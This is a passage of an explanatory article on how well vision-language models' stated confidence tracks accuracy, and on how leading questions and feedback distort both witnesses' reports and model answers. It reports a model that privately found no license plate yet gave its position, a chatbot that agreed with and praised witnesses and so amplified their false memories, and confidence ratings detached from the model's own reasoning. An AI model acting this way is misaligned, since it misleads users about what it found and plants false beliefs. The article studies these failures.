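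Stronger models had a similar problem with harder images. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about laboratory images such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 26.5% correct. Seven of the nine models gave enough low confidence ratings for a comparison. The answers they rated 4 or 5 out of 5 were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than their other answers, so their confidence was somewhat informative. But even the best model's high-confidence answers were right only 30% of the time, and the prompt had defined a rating of 4 as "likely correct." Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a 4 or 5 to more than 96% of its answers.

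The newest results concern text, and they show large differences between models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing and state their confidence:

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 17% | 23% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 14% | 1.3% |
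| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Overconfidence is no longer universal, but it is still common. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on almost every question but was right about 82% of the time.

A model's typical confidence can also reflect the model more than its answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that average confidence on the same task ranged from 62% to 88% across six models. Only Claude Fable 5 was reliably more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Three models were more confident when they were wrong.

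### A signal that the stated number leaves out

A model may have useful information about its own errors and still state the same number every time. The July 2026 study *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* found this when Qwen2-VL-2B named dishes in clean and degraded food photographs. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. The study's result for clean photographs rests on a single wrong answer, so these degraded conditions, with more errors, are better evidence:

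| Condition | Correct | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the first four rows, the token probabilities would have helped a user find mistakes far more than the stated confidence would. In severe low light, neither helped much. Accuracy fell 77 points from its level on clean photographs, while internal confidence fell by 6 points and stated confidence by 3. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a usable number, and its internal confidence detected errors less consistently.

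The study used only one prompt to obtain Qwen2-VL's numbers, and the examples in that prompt may have encouraged the model to keep answering 90%. But high stated confidence is common among small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

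Experiments on the inner workings of text models suggest that stated confidence can have a better basis. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form an internal representation of confidence while answering, before being asked for a rating, and later retrieve it. This representation predicted the stated number better than token probabilities alone did. It appears to reflect how well the answer fits the question, so the stated number may be partly a judgment of that particular answer.

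### Training a model to state better numbers

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) note that a VLM can misread an image, or read it correctly and reason badly. Their method therefore has the model describe the image, write out its reasoning, answer, and then give two confidence scores from 0 to 10, one for seeing and one for reasoning.

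The system rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them with the harmonic mean:

$$\Phi=\frac{2\,c_{\text{see}}\,c_{\text{reason}}}{c_{\text{see}}+c_{\text{reason}}}$$

Suppose the model rates its confidence in its reasoning 9 out of 10 and in its view of the image 3 out of 10. The combined confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, (2 × 0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.45. An ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, which makes sense because good reasoning usually can't make up for a misread image.

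Next comes the reward, a number that tells the training process how good a response was. Leaving out the weights on its parts, the reward for the answer and its combined confidence is

$$R=z-(\Phi-z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.45, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.55² = 0.70 and a wrong one earns −0.45² = −0.20. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 would earn −0.90. As with the Brier score, the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

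The score for seeing needs its own target, but nobody had labeled which descriptions were correct. Xiao and colleagues estimated this from the model's behavior. They hid 80% of the image at random and measured how much the model's token probabilities for the description changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image and is not a guess from the wording of the question. They also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Their estimate of visual certainty is

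$$S=\log D-\log H$$

where *D* is the change caused by hiding the image and *H* is the entropy. They convert *S* to a number between 0 and 1 and penalize the squared gap between it and the score for seeing. The estimate is imperfect. When they had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, it separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 0.75.

Training used 12,000 questions. The model answered each one several times, and the process made responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In the poorly rewarded responses, it penalized the parts of the description with low visual certainty slightly more. These are the average results on 13 sets of questions, mostly mathematics and logic with diagrams:

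| | Qwen3-VL-4B before | After | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52% | 73% | 61% | 76% |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0.421 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.071 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Asking for two scores made almost no difference by itself. An earlier training method with a single score reached an expected calibration error of 0.167 on the smaller model, and splitting that score in two lowered the error only to 0.164. Most of the further improvement came from the visual certainty estimate, which lowered the error to 0.121.

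The trained model's confidence depended on having an image. When Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from one set of questions, the smaller model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%. Before training, removing them lowered it only from 93% to 70%.

### Whether the trained confidence reflects what the model wrote

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, asked whether a model's confidence depends on its own description, reasoning and answer. A witness who described a tall man and then picked a short one should become less sure when she notices the conflict. Yang and colleagues looked for similar drops in confidence in Qwen3-VL and in the versions trained with VL-Calibration.

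They first replaced one part of the text at a time with a substantially different version and kept the rest. For each pair of versions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible confidence scores. They used a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones, and counted anything up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. On mathematical questions about images, the 4-billion-parameter models produced these results:

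| Part replaced | Confidence nearly unchanged, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Two different descriptions of an image can both be accurate, so unchanged confidence is sometimes reasonable. It is harder to justify in the last row, because two different answers to a mathematical question can't normally both be right. Yet the trained model usually gave both answers almost the same confidence.

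In the second test, Yang and colleagues let the models write their responses, then hid 25%, 50%, 75% or all of that text from them before they stated their confidence. Confidence fell modestly as up to 75% of the text was hidden, then rose when all of it was. Models don't normally encounter hidden text, so the rise may be an artifact. But the models still stated substantial confidence with only the image and question left, which is consistent with stated confidence depending mainly on the kind of question.

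The third test used the model's own expressions of doubt, such as "wait," "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake." At least one appeared in 22.5% of the original model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. Yang and colleagues cut each response just before the phrase and again at the end of the sentence, and measured confidence in the same final answer at both points. Confidence changed by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49% for the trained one, and it did not consistently drop in either. In one response, the original model expressed doubt six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence in that answer 9 out of 10.

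This third result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "Wait" sometimes introduces a successful correction, which should raise confidence. A model that adjusted its confidence sensibly after both good and bad corrections might show no average drop.

Yang and colleagues turned the tests into two scores. One, TGS-self, is the model's average confidence when it can read its own text minus its average confidence when all of that text is hidden. The other, TGS-pair, uses texts written by other models, with and without a deliberate error, such as a wrong color in the description, a slip in the arithmetic or a changed answer. It is the average confidence in the good version minus the average confidence in the flawed one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages over ten sets of questions were:

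| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| TGS-self | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.084 | 0.065 |

An error in the text lowered the trained model's confidence by an average of only 6.5 percentage points, less than before training, although its low calibration error (0.081) makes it look trustworthy. Errors in the description of the image generally had the least effect.

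The negative TGS-self doesn't prove that the model ignores its own text, because the score compares averages. A model that is right on 8 of 10 questions could give 100% confidence to the correct answers and 0% to the wrong ones when its text is visible, but 80% to all of them when the text is hidden. Its confidence would depend entirely on what it wrote, but the average would be 80% both times, so TGS-self would be zero. The replacement test and TGS-pair avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence that the training did not tie confidence to the text.

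This can happen because the reward depends on whether confidence matches correctness, and a model can improve that match by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right, without checking its reasoning. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, tested mostly on mathematical questions, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

### When a score that only sorts is good enough

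Someone deciding which answers to double-check may not care where the confidence comes from. The trained model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77, which is a real improvement for that user, however the model used its text.

A model can score well without assessing its individual answers. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 questions about the color of an object right, and reads 60 of 100 dials correctly. It states 95% confidence for every color and 60% for every dial. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.75, close to the trained model's. A person with time to check 100 of the 200 answers would catch 40 of the 45 errors by checking all the dials, compared with about 22 by checking answers at random.

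This is enough when a user has many answers of several kinds, the errors are concentrated in some of them, and the mix stays the same as in testing. The numbers don't have to be accurate. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 100 open mathematical conjectures. The model's estimates averaged 62% and it resolved about 10%, but it tended to give higher estimates for the conjectures it resolved. A mathematician could use that ranking to decide which conjectures to try first and ignore the percentages.

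The score drops when a user asks only one kind of question. If a factory uses the model only to read dials, the model will state 60% confidence every time, and its AUROC will fall to 0.5. Researchers can test whether confidence reflects only general difficulty by comparing answers to equally difficult questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this with four models on nine sets of tasks, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. The models' confidence evidently reflected more than general difficulty, although some of it may have come from topics that are unusually hard for a particular model.

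A confidence score based on the kind of question also can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question. If one run reads a dial as 40 and another reads it as 70, both answers get the same score. A user can test for this without token probabilities by taking images with known answers, proposing the right answer in one fresh context and a wrong one in another, and asking the model how likely each is to be correct. If the numbers are usually about the same, they shouldn't influence the choice.

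A success rate learned on clear images no longer applies to dark or foggy ones, and adjusting a model's stated confidence to match that rate can make the confidence less reliable. In the study of food photographs, an adjustment fitted to clean images brought the expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero in several mild conditions but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

Finally, a reader may notice a mistake in the model's description, such as a shadow described as a crack. High confidence is no reason to dismiss the mistake, since the model might have stated the same number whether or not it had made the mistake.

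## Questions that suggest their own answer

Even in a fresh context, a question can suggest its own answer. Lawyers call this a leading question. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, defined it as one whose form or content suggests the desired answer or leads the witness to it. Suppose a photograph shows a person on a bench with a folded newspaper. A questioner could suggest an answer in any of these ways:

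- A presupposition is something that must be true for the question to make sense. "Is the magazine in the upper half or the lower half?" presupposes a magazine.
- Loaded wording describes the subject in a way that favors some answers. "How crumpled is the newspaper?" invites a worse report than "What condition is the newspaper in?"
- Closed options limit the possible answers. "Is the person holding a magazine or a book?" leaves out the newspaper.

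A question can suggest its answer in more than one way. The question about the magazine's position also offers only two answers, and both assume the magazine is there.

### How wording changed witnesses' reports

Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and John Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students wrote an account of it and answered questions. One question was how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students saw that verb, and the others saw one of four alternatives.

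| Verb in the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 mph |
| collided | 39.3 mph |
| bumped | 38.1 mph |
| hit | 34.0 mph |
| contacted | 31.8 mph |

The choice of verb changed the average estimate by 9 mph, while the cars' real speed made almost no difference. In the four films that showed crashes staged at known speeds, students' estimates averaged 38 mph for the crash at 20 mph, 36 mph for the one at 30 mph, and 40 mph and 36 mph for the two at 40 mph.

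Wording also affects what people report about their own lives. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an unpublished study in which Loftus interviewed 40 people about headaches. Those asked whether they got headaches "frequently," and if so how often, reported an average of 2.2 a week. Those asked the same question with "occasionally" reported an average of 0.7. Loftus also asked how many other headache products they had tried. People offered "1? 2? 3?" as possible answers gave an average of 3.3, and people offered "1? 5? 10?" gave an average of 5.2.

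Even using "the" instead of "a" in a question can imply that the item existed. Loftus and Guido Zanni showed 100 students a film of a multiple-car accident and asked about six items, three of which were not in the film. Half the students read questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" Students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen an item, whether or not it had appeared.

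A suggestion can also affect answers to different questions days later. In their second experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of another accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked 50 the same question with "hit," and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, although the film had shown none. In the "smashed" group, 32% said they had, compared with 14% in the "hit" group and 12% of those not asked about speed. The higher speed estimates in the "smashed" group explain only part of the difference. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group and 9% of the "hit" group reported glass.

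Loftus then tested whether a question could add a whole object to a memory. She showed 150 students a videotape of a white sports car, then asked half of them how fast it was going "when it passed the barn" and the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. The videotape contained no barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group and 2.7% of the second said they had seen one.

Perhaps the first group simply remembered reading the word "barn." To check this, she showed 150 students a film, shot from inside a car, in which the car hits a baby carriage pushed by a man. One group then answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that presupposed them, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A third group answered neither. A week later, all three groups answered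 the direct questions, and these shares said yes:

| Not in the film | No earlier question | Direct question earlier | False presupposition earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the start | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Center line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8% | 16% | 29% |

The presuppositions had a much larger effect than merely mentioning an object. The difference between the first two columns could be due to chance. People falsely reported the woman with the carriage most often, probably because the film did show someone pushing it. With only one such item, this only hints that false presuppositions work best when they resemble something real.

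Questions that presuppose something true also raise the number of reports. In another of the 1975 experiments, a car ran a stop sign, and 53% of students whose first question mentioned the sign later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the others. The extra reports were correct, but an investigator who didn't already know about the sign couldn't tell them apart from the false reports of a barn.

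### Whether the memory changes or only the report

These experiments show that a question can change what witnesses report. Loftus initially argued that the question changed the memory itself, which led to a long dispute. *Misinformation and Memory* (Loftus and Hoffman, 1989) explains the dispute with a man who sees a robber take a hammer and then hears another customer mention a screwdriver. When the police ask whether the tool was a hammer or a screwdriver, he says a screwdriver. The customer's remark may have damaged his memory of the hammer. But he may never have noticed the hammer, he may remember both tools and trust the customer more than himself, or he may be guessing.

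In 1985, McCloskey and Zaragoza tested whether a suggestion damages the memory. They left the suggested object out of the final question. In the example, the police would ask whether the tool was a hammer or a wrench. If the suggestion had damaged the memory, misled witnesses should choose the hammer less often than other witnesses. They found no such difference.

Later experiments found that suggestions do some damage to existing memories. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked a separate yes-or-no question about each object. Misled participants were less likely than others to say they had seen the original object. Belli estimated that a suggestion reduced the share of correct responses that came from a real memory by one-fifth, from 32.6% to 26%. Loftus and Hoffman concluded that people in typical experiments accept a suggestion mostly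 because they have no memory to contradict it, with damage to existing memories playing a smaller part and pure guessing almost none.

Loftus and Hoffman doubted the guessing explanation because misled people answer quickly and confidently. In an experiment by Donders, Schooler and Loftus, the fastest responses came from misled participants who chose the suggested object. Speed and confidence accompanied mistakes here, although they are signs of accuracy on a clean first lineup.

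Their reply also mentions an exception that matters for VLMs, which is that people who remember an item almost perfectly are unaffected by misinformation about it because they notice the conflict. No question can damage a photograph, so the dispute over damaged memories does not arise for the image. The only question left is whether the model will accept a suggestion that the image contradicts. If a model behaved like a person with a near-perfect memory, it would notice the conflict and reject the presupposition.

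### The newspaper and the magazine

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied Loftus's 1975 idea to VLMs in *PVFH-Bench*, where PVFH stands for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination." For each of 258 photographs, they had a VLM, Qwen3.5-Plus, choose a clearly visible object and a similar-looking object that was absent. In one photograph, a person on a bench holds a newspaper, and the absent lookalike is a magazine. Two of the four questions about each photograph asked whether an object was there. The other two asked about an absent object's position, so a model could answer correctly only by rejecting the presupposition that the object was there.

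The researchers tested ten models without step-by-step reasoning and compared five of them with their reasoning versions. The table shows the average share of correct answers, with the questions adapted to the newspaper photograph. The last two columns cover only the five models tested both ways.

| Question | Correct answer | Ten models, no reasoning | Five models, no reasoning | Five models, with reasoning |
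|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | There is no television | 73% | 85% | 74% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | There is no magazine | 44% | 61% | 40% |

The models recognized the real objects easily, but when answering without reasoning, five of the ten accepted the lookalike in more than half the questions about its position. Scores on the last question ranged from 75% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 2% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that rejected the question's presupposition for only five of the 258 photographs.

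The 78% and the 44% are not quite on the same scale, because a model that guesses yes or no will be right half the time, while one that accepts the premise of every question will never reject a presupposition. The last two rows are more directly comparable because they use the same form of question and the same scoring. Replacing an ordinary absent object with a lookalike lowered the ten models' average by 29 percentage points, which fits the hint from Loftus's baby carriage.

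Reasoning slightly improved the five models' answers to the direct question about a lookalike but lowered their score on the position question from 61% to 40%. Qwen3.5-Plus fell the most, from 75% to 37%. Two of the five have reasoning versions that were trained separately, which may explain part of their drop. In two other models, users can set the amount of reasoning, but no setting consistently helped.

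In more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors, the same model had correctly denied that the lookalike was present when asked directly, so most of the errors did not come from an inability to tell the objects apart. In the newspaper example, Qwen3.5-Plus began its reasoning by trying to identify "the magazine." It noted that the person was holding what looked like "a newspaper or a large magazine," located it on the person's lap, and concluded that the magazine was mainly in the lower half. It never went back to whether the object was a magazine.

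In another case, the model concluded that the object was absent and still gave a false answer. A user asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. The model wrote that it was confident there was no license plate, but then reasoned that it had to answer anyway, considered which nearby sign the user might mean, and replied that the plate was on the right. A user who saw only this reply would not know that the model had found no plate.

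A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer, so these traces are only suggestive. But a measurement inside one or more models supports them. In 50 matched pairs of questions, the answer tokens attended 17% more to the real object when the question presupposed the lookalike than when it asked about the lookalike directly. The false answers therefore seem to come from treating the real object, such as a newspaper, as evidence of the lookalike, such as a magazine, rather than from ignoring the image.

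Some of these answers are arguably helpful. A person asked where "the magazine" was might also assume the speaker meant the newspaper and give its position. That does little harm in casual conversation, but in an insurance claim or a police report, the answer would seem to confirm an object that was never there. The model should therefore correct the name before giving the position.

The scores depend partly on which model grades such answers. Another Qwen model graded them originally. When Wang and colleagues regraded the answers with GPT-5.4-mini, the ten models' average on the last question fell from 44% to 42%, but Seed-2.0-Lite's score fell from 69% to 54%. Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the object's name and then gave a position anyway, which GPT-5.4-mini accepted less often. A manual check found that 113 of 114 supposedly absent objects were absent. Qwen3.5-Plus may still have had an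 advantage, because it had chosen the lookalikes and already judged them absent.

### Other tests of false presuppositions

*PVFH-Bench* includes no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including some of these companies' closed models, though not their newest. Part of their benchmark consists of questions with false presuppositions about an image. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how often it declined to answer and how well it explained why.

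| | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | 50 | 23 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 5 | 35 |
| o3 | 36 | 22 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63 | 28 | 84 |

Sixteen of the 18 models did worst on multiple choice. This is consistent with a list of options pushing a model to choose one, but the formats may have used different questions, so format alone may not explain the gap. False presuppositions were also a problem for well-known commercial models, and some open models handled them better.

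A question can presuppose other things besides objects. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) sorted false presuppositions about images into thirteen kinds, including wrong colors, numbers, written text, spatial relations and emotions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to examine the premise before answering, and its overall score for recognizing false premises rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. The gain was modest, and the test questions were produced in the same way as the training data.

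### Asking openly, and asking first whether it is there

Interviewers can avoid most suggestions by letting the witness speak first. In the Cognitive Interview, which the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s, the witness mentally returns to the scene and reports everything in her own words. The interviewer starts with open questions, then asks specific ones based on what the witness has already said. If she mentioned a newspaper, for example, the interviewer would have no reason to ask about a magazine.

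A suggestive question can change a witness's answers even when an open question comes first. In both of Loftus and Palmer's experiments, students wrote their own account of the accident before reading a question with "smashed" or "hit," and the verb still changed their answers. Asking the open question first is useful mainly because it records what the witness reported before anyone suggested anything.

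The same order suits a VLM. A user can ask for a description of the image, save it, and then ask about details. If the description mentions a newspaper and a later answer gives the position of a magazine, the user can see the conflict. But a general description omits many details, so an object's absence from it is weak evidence that the object isn't in the image. A narrower open question, such as "What is the person holding?", can ask about an omitted detail without suggesting a particular object.

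A user who needs to know about a particular object is safest asking first whether it is there. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but their results allow an estimate. With reasoning, the five models wrongly accepted 60% of lookalikes when asked for a position and 19% when asked directly whether the object was there. If a user asked for the position only after the model had confirmed the object, at most 19% of lookalikes would lead to a false answer.

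The extra question also has a cost, because the models wrongly denied 2.3% of the objects that were there. Let *f* be the share of questions that presuppose an absent lookalike. The check prevents more errors than it causes if

$$0.41f>0.023(1-f)$$

which holds when *f* is above about 5%. This treats both kinds of error as equally bad and assumes that the models behave the same way when the questions are combined.

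A direct question can mislead too. In thick fog, most of the small models that Fauzan and Surya tested answered "no" about almost every object, so direct questions are better suited to clear images. The middle column of Loftus's results suggests that even a direct question about an absent object might encourage a human witness to falsely report it a week later. A VLM user can avoid that risk by asking the direct question in a fresh context.

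### What checking every presupposition costs

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that telling models to check every question for false presuppositions can make their answers worse overall. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions also tended to reject the most true ones. The study tested text questions with no images.

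Fact-checking was the weak point. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning or outside documents rejected 93% of false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of true ones. With reasoning, it rejected 98% of false ones and accepted 22% of true ones. It did better on questions built from simple facts about people and things, where it accepted 74% of true presuppositions without reasoning.

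Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate of false presuppositions. The researchers read 100 real questions from users of a chatbot and found that 13 contained one. They then scored each method's answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the average scores accordingly:

$$V=0.13\,V_{\text{false}}+0.87\,V_{\text{true}}$$

Here *V*_false is the average score on questions with a false presupposition and *V*_true is the average on the rest. By this measure, simply answering the question was the best method. The reason can be seen in the cancer figures, where only about 17% of the presuppositions that Gemini 3 Flash rejected would be false at a base rate of 13%. This problem doesn't show up in many benchmarks because they consist mostly or entirely of questions with false presuppositions.

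The result is a good reason not to tell a model to be suspicious of every question, but it probably overstates the harm for clear photographs. A model checking a claim about cancer may not know the answer, and in these tests it tended to reject whatever it couldn't confirm, while a model checking for a newspaper has the evidence in the image. The VLMs in *PVFH-Bench* had the opposite tendency, accepting nearly all real objects and too many lookalikes. A base rate of 13% is well above the 5% at which the existence check starts to do more good than harm in those results, although most false presuppositions in everyday use probably don't involve a close lookalike.

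*MMOOC* also suggests that a model can reject false premises and remain useful. Some of its questions contain a misleading premise but can still be answered. On open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 84 for declining questions that a false premise made unanswerable and 91 for answering those that had a valid answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35 and 22, so being worse at declining did not make it better at answering.

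### When a chatbot questions the witness

Chatbots can also ask leading questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these groups answered in a written survey, and the other two were each questioned by a different chatbot. One misleading question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car," although the robbers had come on foot.

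The scripted chatbot only asked the questions. The other chatbot used a language model to respond to each answer, with instructions to agree with the answer and reinforce it. When a participant answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer, praised the participant's attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle.

The memory test then measured how many of the five false details participants reported, and the researchers repeated it a week later:

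| Interview | False details reported at once | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% |
| Written survey | 22% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 27% | 28% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36% | 37% |

The misleading questions had a clear effect even on paper. Asking them through a scripted chatbot made no significant difference, but a chatbot that agreed with participants produced significantly more false reports than either the paper questions or the scripted chatbot. Participants questioned by the agreeing chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as those with no interview, but no more confident in their true ones. The harm therefore came from the wording and the agreement, and the study does not show that a chatbot is worse than a human interviewer who behaves the same way. Feedback after an answer has its own large effect on witnesses and models.

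The gap between the first and last groups shrank from 26 to 16 percentage points in a week, because people who had no interview reported more false details than before. Forgetting may explain this, or the first memory test may have suggested some of the details. As in Loftus's early work, the test recorded what people reported, so some participants may have trusted the chatbot over their own memory of the video, even though that memory hadn't changed.

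*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 180 participants, found that chatbots that slipped false information into a conversation also increased false memories. But a chatbot can help witnesses if it asks suitable questions. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot took a brief, structured account from people who had watched a mock crime, and these witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person.

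## Feedback and pressure after the first answer

In the robbery-video experiment, a chatbot that agreed with people's answers left them with more false memories than one that only asked the questions. A questioner's response to an answer can therefore do harm too. Post-identification feedback is anything that tells witnesses that they chose correctly or incorrectly. Jennifer Thompson received it when the police told her they had suspected Ronald Cotton too. A user's reply to a VLM's first answer is similar.

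Suppose a model reads a gauge in a photograph as 40, states 70% confidence and describes the needle as slightly blurred. The user's reply can have three separate effects:

- The model may become 95% sure of its answer, with no new evidence from the image.
- It may change its answer to 60.
- It may change its account of the image and describe a sharp needle pointing at 60.

Experiments on feedback to witnesses mostly measure how it changes their confidence and their account, because they have already made their choice, while experiments on models mostly measure changes in the answer.

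### Praise after a lineup

In 1998 Wells and Bradfield had people pick someone from a lineup that did not include the culprit, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect," told others that the suspect was a different person, and said nothing to the rest. People who heard the praise later remembered being more certain when they chose. They also remembered getting a better view of the culprit, paying closer attention to him and choosing more easily.

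In 2014 Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined 20 published studies of this effect, with about 7,000 participants. They measured it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{praised}}-\bar{x}_{\text{no feedback}}}{s}$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The middle column below comes from slides for the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*. The last column converts each *d* into a percentage, assuming answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

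| What witnesses reported | *d* | Witnesses without feedback who scored below the average praised witness |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty when choosing | 0.98 | 84% |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 | 84% |
| Ease of the identification | 0.86 | 81% |
| Quality of the view | 0.58 | 72% |
| Attention paid | 0.48 | 68% |

*Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports that, in the same analysis, 29% of mistaken witnesses who had heard praise reported at least 80% confidence, compared with 6% of those who had heard no feedback.

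The changes in reported view and attention matter in American courts. When the police have used a suggestive procedure, a judge can still admit the identification if it seems reliable, and the Supreme Court has listed the witness's certainty, view and attention among the signs of reliability. Praise from the police is one such procedure, and it makes the witness look better on all three.

*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) tested whether waiting would weaken the effect. The researchers showed 253 students a one-minute film of a man planting a bomb in an air shaft, then six photographs that did not include him, and every student picked someone. The table shows how certain the students later said they had been when they chose.

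| Feedback | Feedback and questions at once | Feedback at once, questions two days later | Feedback and questions two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You identified the actual suspect" | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| None | 37% | 44% | 44% |
| "The actual suspect was" someone else | 49% | 45% | 37% |

Both 44% figures come from the same group, because students who got no feedback could not get it early or late. Neither delay made a significant difference, though the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Being told they were wrong did not significantly lower the students' recalled certainty either. It had in 1998, but *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), an earlier review, also found smaller effects for this kind of feedback.

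Witnesses are poor judges of whether feedback has affected them. Of the students who heard praise, 65% said it had not influenced their answer about certainty. Yet these students recalled an average certainty of 67%, compared with 41% among students who were told they were wrong and also said this had not influenced them. Asking witnesses whether a remark affected them is therefore not a useful check.

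Wells and colleagues explain the effect as an inference. People don't usually store a memory of how sure they were or how well they could see. When asked, they work it out from what they now know, so a witness who has apparently picked the right man concludes that she must have had a good view. In a 1999 experiment that supports this explanation, witnesses who spent three minutes privately thinking about their confidence, view and attention before the feedback were largely unaffected by it, presumably because they could remember their own earlier judgment.

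### Why the first statement is the one to keep

The experiments asked witnesses how certain they had been when they chose, and nothing they learned afterwards could change that. Praise from the police does give a witness grounds to be more confident that the man she picked is guilty, because the police usually have some reason to suspect him. But a court that accepts her higher rating counts the same evidence twice, once when the police explain why they suspected him and again through her confidence.

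Feedback also makes later confidence less informative, because it raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. Suppose 40% of accurate witnesses are at least 80% confident before any feedback. With 6% of mistaken witnesses that confident, such confidence is 6.7 times as common among accurate witnesses. After praise, 29% of mistaken witnesses reach that level. Even if praise raised every accurate witness to at least 80%, such confidence would be only 3.4 times as common among accurate witnesses (100 ÷ 29).

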